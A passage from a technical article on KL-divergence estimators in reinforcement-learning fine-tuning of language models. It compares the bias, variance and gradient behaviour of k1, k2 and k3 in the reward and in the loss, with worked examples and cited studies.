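provided that the policy gives some probability to everything the reference can produce. Hence $-\log r + \lambda(r-1)$ has the KL as its mean for any constant $\lambda$, and k3 is the case $\lambda = 1$. The least noisy $\lambda$ depends on both distributions and is hard to calculate, so Schulman chose 1 for a different reason: k3 can then never be negative. The derivative of $r - 1 - \log r$ is $1 - 1/r$, which is negative below $r = 1$ and positive above it. The lowest point is at $r = 1$, where the value is 0.

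The k2 formula is the start of a Taylor expansion. Write $\ell = \log r$, so that

$$k_3 = e^{\ell} - 1 - \ell = \tfrac{1}{2}\ell^2 + \tfrac{1}{6}\ell^3 + \dots$$

and k2 keeps the first term. When the two models give a token nearly the same probability, k2 and k3 are nearly equal. Schulman reaches the same conclusion by treating the mean of k2 as an f-divergence, since all smooth f-divergences agree to second order for nearby distributions. Strictly speaking, $\tfrac{1}{2}(\log r)^2$ is convex only for $r$ below $e \approx 2.72$, so it does not qualify as an f-divergence, but the argument uses only its curvature at $r = 1$ and survives.

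The mean of k2 differs from the KL. The mean of a square is the variance plus the squared mean, so, as the appendix to *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* sets out,

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[k_2] = \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{Var}(\log r) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \Vert \pi_{\text{ref}})^2.$$

This can be above or below the true KL, depending on the shape of the two distributions.

### A vocabulary of two tokens

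Suppose that the policy gives token A a probability of 0.8 and token B 0.2, while the reference gives each 0.5. The true reverse KL is

$$0.8 \ln \tfrac{0.8}{0.5} + 0.2 \ln \tfrac{0.2}{0.5} = 0.8 \times 0.470 - 0.2 \times 0.916 \approx 0.193.$$

For A, $r = 0.5/0.8 = 0.625$, and for B, $r = 0.5/0.2 = 2.5$. These give the following readings:

| | Reading if A | Reading if B | Mean | Standard deviation |
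| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| k1 | 0.470 | −0.916 | 0.193 | 0.555 |
| k2 | 0.110 | 0.420 | 0.172 | 0.124 |
| k3 | 0.095 | 0.584 | 0.193 | 0.195 |

Each mean is 0.8 times the value at A plus 0.2 times the value at B. For k3 that is $0.8 \times 0.095 + 0.2 \times 0.584 \approx 0.193$. Each estimator takes only two values here, so its standard deviation is the gap between them times $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2} = 0.4$. The gaps are 1.386 for k1, 0.309 for k2 and 0.489 for k3. The formula for the mean of k2 gives $\tfrac{1}{2}(0.5545)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.1927)^2 \approx 0.1537 + 0.0186 \approx 0.172$, which matches the weighted average.

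Here k2 varies least but is about 11% too low, while k3 is correct on average with about a third of k1's spread. A better $\lambda$, $\lambda \approx 0.739$, gives an estimate of exactly 0.193 for both tokens and so removes the noise entirely. This works because the example has only two tokens, and adjusting a single number cannot equalise the estimates for a hundred thousand.

Averaging over $n$ samples divides the standard deviation by $\sqrt{n}$ but does not change the bias. With 4 samples, the root-mean-square error in this example is 0.28 for k1, 0.07 for k2 and 0.10 for k3. With 10,000 samples, it is 0.006 for k1, 0.020 for k2 and 0.002 for k3. Above about 55 samples, k3 is more accurate than k2, and above about 700, k1 is too.

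Tang and Munos found the same pattern with 100 options instead of two. They drew the reference's logits, the scores that a model converts into probabilities, from a normal distribution with variance 1, and added a second such draw to get the policy's logits. They averaged each estimator over $n$ samples and measured its mean squared error across 100 repeats of the test. With few samples, k2 and k3 both had less error than k1. As $n$ grew, k2's error levelled off because of its bias, while k3 stayed more accurate than k1 overall. By a rough calculation, the two distributions in this test are about half a nat apart, and the ranking of the estimators depends on that distance.

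### How the distance between the models changes the ranking

Schulman tested the estimators on two normal distributions with variance 1, for which the KL and each estimator's bias and standard deviation have exact formulas. If the true KL is $K$, the log-ratio $-\log r$ is normal with mean $K$ and variance $2K$. The standard deviation is $\sqrt{2K}$ for k1, $\sqrt{2K^2 + 2K^3}$ for k2 and $\sqrt{e^{2K} - 1 - 2K}$ for k3. On average, k2 is too high by $K^2/2$. The table gives the standard deviations and this bias as multiples of the true KL.

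| True KL (nats) | k1 noise | k2 bias | k2 noise | k3 noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.005 | 20 | 0.0025 | 1.42 | 1.42 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.25 | 1.73 | 1.70 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.45 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 0.63 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 30 |

Schulman simulated the cases where the true KL is 0.005 and 0.5, using ten million samples, and got the same figures to within sampling error. The other two rows come from the formulas.

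When the KL is 0.005, estimating it to within 10% takes about 40,000 samples with k1 and about 200 with k3. This advantage at small KL made k3 popular. As two models get closer, the KL shrinks with the square of the log-ratio, but k1's noise shrinks only in proportion to the log-ratio, so the noise grows relative to the KL. The noise of k2 and k3 shrinks as fast as the KL does.

In this normal case, however, k3 becomes noisier than k1 once the KL exceeds about 0.63 nats, and at 5 nats it is nearly 50 times noisier. Schulman concluded that k3 "appears to be a strictly better estimator" than k2, which is right for the distances he tested. But at 2 nats, a single k2 estimate has a smaller typical error than a single k3 estimate, although neither is very useful.

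### Why k3 fails on rare tokens

k3 can be very noisy because $r$ has no upper limit. When the policy gives a token a much lower probability than the reference does, $r$ is very large for that token, but the policy almost never samples it. Suppose training moves the policy from (0.8, 0.2) to (0.99, 0.01), with the reference still at (0.5, 0.5). The true KL is now 0.637. k3 is 0.188 for 99% of samples and 45.1 for the other 1%. Its mean is correct, but an average over 4 samples is 0.188 about 96% of the time, less than a third of the true value. The standard deviation of k3 is 4.5, against 0.46 for k1. k2 has a mean of 0.307, about half the true value.

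*Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) proves that the covariance between $-\log r$ and $r - 1$ is minus the sum of the reverse and forward KL, so adding $\lambda(r - 1)$ to k1 always reduces the noise if $\lambda$ is positive and small enough. The best $\lambda$ is that sum divided by the variance of $r$. k3 uses $\lambda = 1$, so it is less noisy than k1 only if the variance of $r$ is less than twice the sum of the two KLs. In the (0.8, 0.2) example, the variance of $r$ is 0.56 and twice the sum is 0.83, so k3 is less noisy. In the (0.99, 0.01) example, they are 24 and 4.5, so k3 is noisier. As the policy's probability for some token falls to zero, the variance of $r$ grows without limit but k1's noise does not, because a logarithm grows too slowly to make up for the token's rarity.

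Amini and colleagues also tested the estimators on real language models. They started with a GPT-2 model tuned on film reviews and trained it further on pairs of better and worse responses so that it would write positive reviews. To estimate the KL between the two models, they sampled 4,000 continuations for each of 512 prompts of 2 to 8 tokens. With one sample per prompt, k1 gave 6.76 nats with a standard deviation of 0.16, and the k3 formula gave 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54. With the best $\lambda$, which they fitted on 1,000 samples, the estimate was 6.76 ± 0.16, no better than k1.

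The low estimate of 6.28 is odd for an unbiased estimator. Amini and colleagues attribute it to numerical instability in computing $r$. The difference between k3 and k1 is the sample average of $r - 1$, so $r$ must have averaged about 0.52 in their samples, although its expected value is 1. A simpler possible explanation is that the samples missed some of the negative reviews that the original model often wrote and the new one almost never writes. Amini and colleagues attribute k3's large spread to those same reviews.

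This result is no reason to avoid k3 in training code, because Amini and colleagues applied k3 to whole responses, while GRPO applies it to each token. The choice doesn't affect k1, since the log-ratio of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios. Both versions of k3 are unbiased, because the token-level KLs add up to the sequence-level KL, but their variances differ greatly. For example, take a response of 1,000 tokens with a KL of 0.001 nats at each token and independent, normally distributed log-ratios. The total KL is 1 nat, and the standard deviation of the estimate is about 1.4 for k1, 2.1 for k3 on the whole response, and 0.045 for k3 summed over tokens.

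Real text is less regular than this. At most positions a trained model is almost certain of the next token and the two models agree, and a few positions account for most of the KL. At those positions the policy may well have made some token rare, so per-token k3 has the same weakness in a milder form. It is almost essential to apply k2 per token. If k2 were applied to a whole response with a KL of 6.76, its mean would include half the squared KL, which alone is 23 nats.

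### The forward KL from the policy's samples

Schulman's method also gives an unbiased, non-negative estimator of the forward KL from policy samples, $r \log r - (r - 1)$. In the (0.8, 0.2) example, it equals 0.081 for A and 0.791 for B. These values average to 0.223 when weighted by the policy's probabilities, which is the true forward KL.

The rare-token problem is worse here because most of the forward KL comes from tokens that the policy now rarely samples. With the policy at (0.99, 0.01), the forward KL is 1.61, but 99 samples in 100 give an estimate of 0.15 and the other gives 147. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* describes the alternative of sampling from the reference and using the k1 and k3 formulas with the ratio inverted. Training code rarely does this because it would need a separate set of responses from the reference model.

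### Tokens sampled from another model

All the proofs above assume that the tokens come from the policy whose probabilities appear in the formula. This assumption often fails because training programs usually sample a batch of responses and then update the policy several times on that batch. After the first update, the tokens are from an older version of the policy.

Suppose the tokens in the two-token example are sampled from an out-of-date copy of the policy with probabilities (0.6, 0.4), while the current policy is at (0.8, 0.2) and the reference is at (0.5, 0.5). The values for A and B are the same as in the table, but A is now sampled 60% of the time. The means become −0.085 for k1, 0.234 for k2 and 0.290 for k3. The true reverse KL is 0.193 and the true forward KL is 0.223, so none of the three means equals either KL. According to the documentation for *k3_kl_token_estimate* in TorchRL,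 PyTorch's reinforcement-learning library, the k3 estimate is unbiased only on tokens sampled from the distribution being scored. On other tokens the result is still a non-negative measure of difference, but it "no longer estimates either KL divergence".

The standard correction multiplies each token's estimate by an importance weight, the current policy's probability for the token divided by the old copy's. In the example the weights are $0.8/0.6 \approx 1.33$ for A and $0.2/0.4 = 0.5$ for B, and the weighted mean of k1 is $0.6 \times 1.33 \times 0.470 - 0.4 \times 0.5 \times 0.916 \approx 0.193$ again. This corrects for the choice of the current token but not for the text before it, which also came from the old copy. Amini and colleagues therefore weight the whole response by the ratio of its probabilities under the two policies. This is exact, but the ratio can be very noisy over hundreds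 of tokens, so the correction probably helps only when the old copy is close to the current policy.

### Using the whole next-token distribution

The estimators k1, k2 and k3 use only one token's probabilities at each position. A program can instead compute the exact token-level KL at each position and sum it along the sampled response.

This is an instance of Rao-Blackwellisation, a standard statistical technique that reduces noise by replacing part of a random quantity with its average wherever that average can be calculated. Amini and colleagues prove that the resulting estimator of the sequence-level KL is unbiased, never negative, and never noisier than k1. The remaining noise comes from which texts the policy sampled, since the KL at later positions depends on the earlier tokens.

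For the two-token response from the first section, the sequence-level KL is 0.40. The k1 estimate ranges from −3.22 when both tokens are B to 0.59 when the first token is A, with a standard deviation of 0.59. The Rao-Blackwellised estimate is 0.37 if the first token is A and 0.74 if it is B, which reduces the standard deviation to 0.11.

On the film-review models the gain was smaller. The Rao-Blackwellised estimate was 6.76 with a standard deviation of 0.11, against 0.16 for k1, which is about half the variance and roughly equivalent to doubling the samples. Amini and colleagues also fine-tuned the film-review model by reinforcement learning, with a classifier's score for positive sentiment as the reward and either k1's or the Rao-Blackwellised version of the KL gradient. Over five runs each, the reward and KL of the k1 runs varied widely, while the Rao-Blackwellised runs all reached high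 reward at a moderate KL. They then trained 18 models with each version, at penalty coefficients between 0.01 and 0.1, and found the Pareto front, the models that no other model beat on both reward and KL. The Rao-Blackwellised version produced 76% of the models on the front, and 95% of those with a KL below 5 nats. This is good evidence for a small model writing film reviews, but the test did not include k3 and does not show how well the gain carries over to long chains of reasoning.

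The exact sum adds little running time. Amini and colleagues point out that the network already does more work than this per token to produce the distribution, so the order of the running time does not change. Memory is the harder problem, because the program has to store a number for every vocabulary token at every position for both models. Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, put current vocabularies at 130,000 to 260,000 tokens. With 130,000 tokens and two bytes per number, a 1,000-token response takes 260 megabytes per model, whereas k3 needs only one number per response token.

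An exact sum also avoids part of the problem with out-of-date samples, because it averages over the current policy's next-token distribution, whichever token the old copy chose. Zhang and Ba conclude that exact KL needs no off-policy correction, which is true at each position taken alone. But the preceding text still comes from the old copy, so the total over the response is not quite the current policy's sequence-level KL.

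### Top-k KL

Zhang and Ba propose a compromise called top-k KL. At each position, it sums the KL terms exactly over the $k$ most likely tokens under the policy. It then samples one token from the rest of the vocabulary, the tail, and adds that token's log-ratio multiplied by the tail's total probability.

For example, suppose the vocabulary has four tokens, with probabilities 0.80, 0.15, 0.04 and 0.01 under the policy and 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 under the reference. The true reverse KL is 0.212. With $k = 2$, the exact part is $0.80 \ln 1.6 + 0.15 \ln 0.5 \approx 0.272$. The other two tokens have total probability 0.05, and the extra token is the third with probability 0.8 and the fourth with probability 0.2. The estimate is then either $0.272 + 0.05 \ln 0.4 \approx 0.226$ or $0.272 + 0.05 \ln 0.1 \approx 0.157$, with a mean of 0.212. Its standard deviation is 0.03, compared with 0.54 for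 k1 and 0.66 for k3. Here k3 does worse than k1 because of the fourth token, which the policy samples once in a hundred draws on average and to which the reference gives ten times the policy's probability.

Zhang and Ba prove that the estimate is unbiased for any $k$ and any choice of the $k$ tokens. It is the exact sum when $k$ equals the vocabulary size and an ordinary one-sample estimate when $k = 0$. Unlike k3, it can be negative, because the tail token contributes a plain log-ratio. Their full version includes a correction term that is always zero in value and affects only the gradient.

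A version that takes less compute leaves out the tail. In the four-token example it always gives 0.272, so it has no noise but a bias of 28%. As with k2, whether the lower noise is worth the bias depends on the number of samples. In a synthetic test of gradient error, Zhang and Ba found that dropping the tail was better with few samples and that the unbiased version was better beyond a certain number. They suggest keeping the tail term when $k$ is small and considering its removal when $k$ is large.

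In their main experiment with top-k KL, Zhang and Ba used reinforcement learning to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer questions with a search engine. The reference was a moving average of the policy's past weights. Accuracy, averaged over seven sets of questions, was 34.8% with k3 and 42.3% with top-k forward KL at $k = 32$. Dropping the extra token for the tail hardly mattered at this $k$, giving 42.2%. Top-k reverse KL reached only 36.4%. Both top-k versions have lower noise, so lower noise alone doesn't explain the gain. The direction of the KL also mattered, as did an added term that rewards spreading probability away from the top tokens, which raised the reverse version to 42.5%.

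## What gradient does each estimator produce in the reward and in the loss?

Training uses the gradient of the KL penalty, not its value, and Schulman's post does not show which formulas give the right gradient. Yihua Zhang (2025) points out in *Re-understanding KL Approximation from an RL-for-LLM Lens* that the post deals with probability distributions in general and does not discuss reinforcement learning of language models.

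### The two parts of the gradient

Let $k_\theta(y)$ be any estimate of the KL computed from a sampled response $y$. Its average over the policy's samples is $\sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\, k_\theta(y)$. The parameters $\theta$ appear twice, once in the probability of drawing $y$ and once in the formula for $k$, so the product rule gives two terms:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[k_\theta(y)] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[\nabla_\theta k_\theta(y)]}_{\text{path-wise part}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[k_\theta(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)]}_{\text{score-function part}}.$$

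The path-wise part of the gradient comes from changes in the number computed on each sample, with the samples held fixed, and the score-function part comes from changes in the probability of drawing each sample, with those numbers held fixed.

Training code usually computes only one of the two parts of the gradient, depending on whether the penalty is in the reward or in the loss. In the reward, the code treats $k$ as a constant (using a "stop-gradient" operation) and the policy-gradient rule multiplies it by $\nabla \log \pi$, which gives only the score-function part. In the loss, the code differentiates the formula for $k$ but not the random draw of a token, which gives only the path-wise part.

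If $k$ is an unbiased estimate of the KL at every setting of the parameters, the two parts sum to the true gradient of the KL, but neither part has to equal it alone. Tang and Munos describe the common mistake as inferring $\mathbb{E}[\nabla k] = \nabla \mathrm{KL}$ from $\mathbb{E}[k] = \mathrm{KL}$, which drops the score-function part.

### All six cases on two tokens

In the earlier example, the policy gives token A probability 0.8 and token B 0.2, and the reference gives each 0.5. All gradients here are with respect to $z$, the policy's logit for A. The true reverse-KL gradient is 0.222, so raising $z$ by 0.01 raises the reverse KL from 0.1927 to 0.1950. The forward-KL gradient is 0.300, so the same step raises the forward KL by 0.0030. Gradient descent lowers $z$ when the gradient is positive, so a positive gradient means that the penalty lowers A's probability and moves the policy back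 towards the reference.

Two facts are enough to work out every case. The first is that $\nabla \log \pi$ equals $1 - 0.8 = 0.2$ when the sample is A and $-0.8$ when it is B. The second is that the reference does not depend on $\theta$, so $\nabla \log r = -\nabla \log \pi$ and $\nabla r = -r\, \nabla \log \pi$. Differentiating the three formulas then gives

$$\nabla k_1 = \nabla \log \pi, \qquad \nabla k_2 = -\log r\, \nabla \log \pi, \qquad \nabla k_3 = (1 - r)\, \nabla \log \pi.$$

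Every placement therefore produces some weight times $\nabla \log \pi$. In the reward, the weight is the estimate itself.

| Estimator and placement | Weight on $\nabla \log \pi$ | Gradient if A | Gradient if B | Average | What the average equals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| k1 in reward | $-\log r$ | 0.094 | 0.733 | 0.222 | reverse-KL gradient |
| k1 in loss | $1$ | 0.200 | −0.800 | 0 | zero |
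| k2 in reward | $\tfrac{1}{2}(\log r)^2$ | 0.022 | −0.336 | −0.050 | neither KL's gradient |
| k2 in loss | $-\log r$ | 0.094 | 0.733 | 0.222 | reverse-KL gradient |
| k3 in reward | $r - 1 - \log r$ | 0.019 | −0.467 | −0.078 | reverse minus forward |
| k3 in loss | $1 - r$ | 0.075 | 1.200 | 0.300 | forward-KL gradient |

For example, with k3 in the loss, A gives a gradient of $(1 - 0.625) \times 0.2 = 0.075$, B gives $(1 - 2.5) \times (-0.8) = 1.2$, and the average is $0.8 \times 0.075 + 0.2 \times 1.2 = 0.30$.

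Several groups have derived the loss rows independently. *KDRL* (2025), a paper on combining reinforcement learning with distillation, in which a model learns to imitate a stronger one, finds that k3 has an unbiased value and a biased gradient, while k2 has a biased value and an unbiased gradient. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* proves the same result. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, reports it and recommends k2. The survey's formula for k3 is wrong, though, because it keeps Schulman's form but inverts $r$, defining it as the policy's probability over the reference's. In the two-token example that version averages 0.167, where the true KL is 0.193.

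For the f-divergences described earlier, the gradient of $D_f$ is $\mathbb{E}_\pi[f'(u)\, \nabla \log \pi]$, where $u = \pi/\pi_{\text{ref}} = 1/r$, so each weight in the table acts as the derivative $f'(u)$ of some penalty. To restrain the policy, the weight must rise with $u$, so that the penalty lowers the probability of tokens that have become more likely than under the reference and raises the probability of those that have become less likely. The weights $\log u$ (reverse KL) and $1 - 1/u$ (forward KL) both rise with $u$, while the weight for k1 in the loss is constant. The weights for k2 and k3 in the reward fall until $u = 1$ and then rise, so they penalise a token for becoming either more or less likely.

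### k1: the right gradient in the reward, noise in the loss

For k1, the path-wise part of the gradient is the average of $\nabla \log \pi$, which is zero because probabilities sum to one. The score-function part is therefore the whole gradient, and placing k1 in the reward computes this part. The early papers by Ziegler and colleagues and by OpenAI thus had the correct gradient for their stated objective. The same formula can also serve as the entire reward. *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026), a paper on distillation, uses the log of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's as the reward. An appendix identifies this reward as the negative of k1 and distinguishes it from k2 and k3.

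Subtracting a baseline from a reward that includes the KL estimate changes the gradient's noise but not its average. Tang and Munos suggest subtracting the mean log-ratio of the other samples as an estimate of the true KL, which they call a near-optimal baseline. In their test with 100 options, this slightly reduced the gradient's variance. But in the two-token example, subtracting the true KL of 0.193 raises the standard deviation of a one-sample gradient from 0.26 to 0.33, because the best baseline there is −0.64.

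In the loss, k1 contributes a gradient of $\beta\, \nabla \log \pi$ for every sampled token, which is the same as subtracting $\beta$ from every token's reward weight. This gradient averages to zero, but in any particular batch it pushes some tokens up and others down arbitrarily. Increasing $\beta$ therefore adds noise without holding the policy any closer to the reference. Tang and Munos started a policy away from its target and applied only the KL updates, with four samples per step. With k1 in the loss, the KL rose over time. They think the zero-mean updates made the parameters drift at random, which is consistent with the gradient above.

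### k2: a poor estimate with the right derivative

The gradient of k2, $\tfrac{1}{2}(\log r)^2$, is $-\log r\, \nabla \log \pi$, which is also the gradient that k1 gives in the reward. For a single token, k2 in the loss and k1 in the reward therefore agree on every sample, as the table shows. The bias in k2's value does not matter here because the update uses only its gradient.

Among formulas that depend only on $r$, k2 is essentially the only one with this property. To give the reverse-KL gradient for every pair of distributions, the weight must equal $-\log r$ plus a constant. Differentiating a formula $g(r)$ gives the weight $-r\, g'(r)$. Setting this equal to $-\log r + c$ and integrating gives

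$$g(r) = \tfrac{1}{2}(\log r)^2 - c \log r + \text{constant},$$

which is k2 plus any multiple of k1. The same calculation for the forward KL gives $g(r) = r - c \log r$. k3 is the case $c = 1$ (less a constant), and the plain ratio $r$ would do as well.

In the reward, k2 loses its advantage. The weight $\tfrac{1}{2}(\log r)^2$ is never negative, and it is the same whether a token has become twice as likely or half as likely. In the example, B's probability has changed by a factor of 2.5 and A's by a factor of 1.6, so B has the larger penalty, 0.420 against 0.110. The update then lowers B's probability even though B is already too rare, which is why the average gradient, −0.050, has the wrong sign.

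### k3: where the forward KL comes from

k3 is k1 plus the control variate $r - 1$, whose mean under the policy is zero. That mean stays zero for every setting of the parameters, so the total gradient of $r - 1$ is zero too. Its two parts, however, are not zero. The path-wise part is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\nabla r] = -\sum_y \pi(y)\, \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi(y)}\, \nabla \log \pi(y) = -\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, \nabla \log \pi(y) = \nabla\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \Vert \pi).$$

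The policy's probability cancels, so the average over the policy's samples becomes an average over the reference's samples. The score-function part is the negative of this, because the two parts sum to zero. Adding the pieces of k3 gives the following.

| Term | In the loss (path-wise) | In the reward (score-function) | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $-\log r$ | 0 | 0.222 | 0.222 |
| $r - 1$ | 0.300 | −0.300 | 0 |
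| k3 | 0.300 | −0.078 | 0.222 |

Schulman added $r - 1$ to make a KL measurement less noisy. In the loss, it is the only term whose gradient is nonzero on average, and its average gradient is that of a forward-KL penalty.

Tang and Munos extend this point by changing the size of the control variate. The estimate $-\log r + \lambda(r - 1)$ has the reverse KL as its mean for any $\lambda$, but its average gradient in the loss is $\lambda\, \nabla \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \Vert \pi)$. In the example, $\lambda = 0$ gives a gradient of 0 and so no restraint, $\lambda = 1$ gives 0.300 and $\lambda = 2$ gives 0.600. Setting $\lambda = -1$ gives −0.300, which pushes the policy away from the reference, although the estimate is still unbiased. The strength of the k3 penalty in the loss therefore depends on $\lambda$, which Schulman set to 1 so that the estimate could not be negative. Tang and Munos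 call the regularising effect "completely incidental".

At $\lambda \approx 0.739$, as the previous section found, the estimate is 0.193 for both tokens, so it has no noise. Its gradient in the loss is $0.739 \times 0.300 = 0.222$, which is the true reverse-KL gradient. The two gradients match because, when an estimate is the same for every sample, the score-function part is that constant times the average of $\nabla \log \pi$, which is zero, so the path-wise part is the whole gradient. For the same reason, code can put an exact next-token KL, summed over the vocabulary, straight into the loss and get the right token-level gradient.

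k3 in the loss can also produce very large gradients on rare samples. With the policy at (0.99, 0.01), the average forward gradient is 0.49, but almost all of it comes from a gradient of 48.5 on B, which is sampled one time in a hundred. k2 in the loss gives 3.9 on that sample. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports this weakness in GRPO, DeepSeek's own earlier method. When the policy's probability for a token is far below the reference's, k3's gradient puts an unbounded weight on raising that probability, and the paper attributes degraded samples and unstable training to the resulting noise.

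In the same case, the average reverse-KL gradient at (0.99, 0.01) is only 0.045, about a tenth of the forward-KL gradient. As the policy's probability for a token approaches zero, the reverse-KL gradient on its logit also approaches zero, while the forward-KL gradient approaches 0.5 in magnitude, the reference's probability for that token. Replacing k3 in the loss with k1 in the reward at the same $\beta$ therefore changes the strength of the penalty as well as the direction of the KL.

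### k3 in the reward can push the policy away

With k3 in the reward, the average gradient is the reverse-KL gradient minus the forward one. Near the reference these almost cancel. Write $\pi = \pi_{\text{ref}}(1 + \varepsilon)$ for each token, as before. The weights are then

$$-\log r = \varepsilon - \tfrac{1}{2}\varepsilon^2 + \dots, \qquad 1 - r = \varepsilon - \varepsilon^2 + \dots,$$

and their difference, which is k3 itself, starts at $\tfrac{1}{2}\varepsilon^2$. The first-order term, which does the restraining when the policy has moved only a little, is gone. At (0.55, 0.45) the reverse gradient is 0.0497 and the forward gradient 0.0500, so k3 in the reward gives −0.0003, less than a hundredth of the intended pull and in the wrong direction.

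Near the reference, k3 in the reward tends to make unlikely tokens less likely, whether their probability has risen or fallen, so it can move the policy toward the reference or away from it. Suppose the reference is (0.8, 0.2) over tokens A and B. k3 in the reward raises A's probability both from (0.78, 0.22), which moves the policy back toward the reference, and from (0.82, 0.18), which moves it further away. In both cases the penalty falls mostly on B, because the same absolute change is a larger ratio for the rarer token.

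This placement becomes dangerous as the policy moves further from the reference. At a single position, it follows on average the gradient of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \Vert \pi_{\text{ref}}) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \Vert \pi)$, which training minimizes. In the example with an even reference, this difference is −0.03 at (0.8, 0.2) and −0.98 at (0.99, 0.01). It has no lower limit, because the forward KL grows without bound as the probability of B approaches zero. At (0.99, 0.01) the average gradient is −0.44, which pushes the policy away from the reference ten times as strongly as the correct gradient would pull it back. The penalty therefore rewards the policy for lowering the probability of tokens that are likely under the reference, and increasing $\beta$ increases that reward.

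Shah and colleagues checked the signs and sizes in a model small enough for its gradients to be computed exactly. The model writes sequences of zeros and ones, and the chance of a one depends on how many ones came before. They compared the exact gradient with 200 estimates, each from 1,000 sampled sequences. Of the four placements they tested, which did not include k2, only k1 in the reward had low bias. k3 in the reward had the highest bias, and k1 in the loss had fairly low variance but high bias. Tang and Munos ran a similar check with 100 options and a growing number of samples. The error of the correct gradient kept falling, while the errors of k1 and k3 in the loss levelled off, which indicates a bias that more samples cannot remove.

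### Restoring the missing part

Since each placement supplies half of the gradient, putting the same estimate in both places supplies all of it. This works for any unbiased estimate when the samples come from the current policy, though Shah and colleagues add that it holds up to a normalising factor, because code may divide the two terms by different counts. For k3 on one token the sum is

$$(r - 1 - \log r)\, \nabla \log \pi + (1 - r)\, \nabla \log \pi = -\log r\, \nabla \log \pi.$$

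The ratio $r$ cancels on every sample, so the correction removes the control variate from the gradient, along with its large weights on rare tokens. For k1 the sum is $(1 - \log r)\, \nabla \log \pi$, which has the right average and differs from the gradient of k1 in the reward only by a baseline of −1. Putting k2 in both the reward and the loss gives the true gradient of k2's mean, which is 0.172 in the example (by chance the same number as the mean itself). This is worse than putting k2 in the loss alone, which gives the correct 0.222.

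A single loss term can produce the same result. Zhang and Ba multiply k3 by the policy's probability divided by a stop-gradient copy of itself. This factor always equals 1, but its derivative is $\nabla \log \pi$, which restores the score-function part of the gradient. They call the result K3++ and write that the correction "converts the gradient from forward KL to reverse KL". Their simpler K4 multiplies the same factor by a stop-gradient copy of k1. *DeepSeek-V3.2* multiplies k3 by the importance weight from the previous section, mainly to correct for old samples. When the samples are fresh, this weight behaves like Zhang and Ba's factor, so it also corrects the KL direction. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* describes k3+, which has k3's value and k2's gradient.

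On fresh samples, K3++, K4 and k3+ have the same gradient for each token, $-\log r\, \nabla \log \pi$. They differ in the value the program logs, which is the k3 estimate for K3++ and k3+ and the noisier k1 estimate for K4.

A developer who wants to penalize the forward KL can also use an estimator whose value and gradient both correspond to it. Zhang and Ba's K5 has the forward KL as its mean value and $(1 - r)\, \nabla \log \pi$ as its gradient, which is the same gradient that k3 gives in the loss on every sample. A run with k3 in the loss therefore already penalizes the forward KL at each token, but it logs an estimate of the reverse KL, which can move differently from the forward KL.

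### From one token to a whole response

In a response of $T$ tokens, the reward placement multiplies the sum of the estimates by the gradient of the whole response's log-probability. The loss placement differentiates each token's estimate separately:

$$\text{reward: } \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\Big(\sum_t k_t\Big) \sum_s \nabla \log \pi(y_s \mid y_{<s})\Big], \qquad \text{loss: } \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \nabla k_t\Big].$$

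With k1 in the reward, the estimator multiplies the log-ratio of the whole response by the gradient of its log-probability, so its average is the gradient of the sequence-level reverse KL. With k1 in the loss, the gradient still averages to zero.

With k2 or k3 in the loss, the text before each token stays fixed and only the next-token distribution changes. k2 then gives the sum of the token-level reverse-KL gradients, which leaves out the effect of a token on the KLs that come after it. k3 gives

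$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\Big[\sum_t \nabla\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid y_{<t}) \Vert \pi(\cdot \mid y_{<t})\big)\Big],$$

a forward KL at each position, along text that the policy wrote. A true sequence-level forward KL would average over text that the reference wrote. Tang and Munos conclude that k3 in the loss does not give even part of the gradient of any existing sequence-level divergence. The difference matters where the policy has stopped producing something. In the two-token response from the first section, everything after B counts for a fifth of what it would under the true forward KL. The penalty does pull the first token back towards B, but it does little to keep the policy's behaviour after B intact.

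k3 in the reward needs one more step, because each ratio $r_t$ multiplies the gradient of every token in the response. Almost all of these products average to zero. For a later token $s > t$, the gradient $\nabla \log \pi(y_s \mid y_{<s})$ averages to zero whatever came before it. For an earlier token $s < t$, the ratio $r_t$ averages to one whatever the text before it, and the remaining $\nabla \log \pi$ averages to zero. Only $s = t$ survives, and it gives minus the token-level forward-KL gradient. The total is the sequence-level reverse-KL gradient minus the token-level forward-KL gradient, as Shah and colleagues derive. Adding k3 to the loss as well cancels the second term exactly and leaves the full sequence-level gradient. K3++ and its relatives, which act on each token separately in the loss, restore only the token-level one.

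k2 behaves in an unexpected way when code applies it to a whole response in the loss. Differentiating $\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\sum_t \log r_t\big)^2$ gives the log-ratio of the response times the gradient of its log-probability, which is again the sequence-level reverse-KL gradient. The previous section showed that this quantity is a hopeless estimate of the KL, but as a loss it is exact on average, for the same reason that per-token k2 is. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) applies this idea to diffusion language models, which fill in a text over several passes instead of writing it from left to right. These models have no cheap exact probability for a response, so the method uses a lower bound on its logarithm for both models. k3 would exponentiate the difference between two such bounds, which can be large for long texts, whereas k2 only squares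 it. The gradient is correct only as far as the bounds stand in well for the true log-probabilities.

### Is the forward KL in GRPO a bug or a design?

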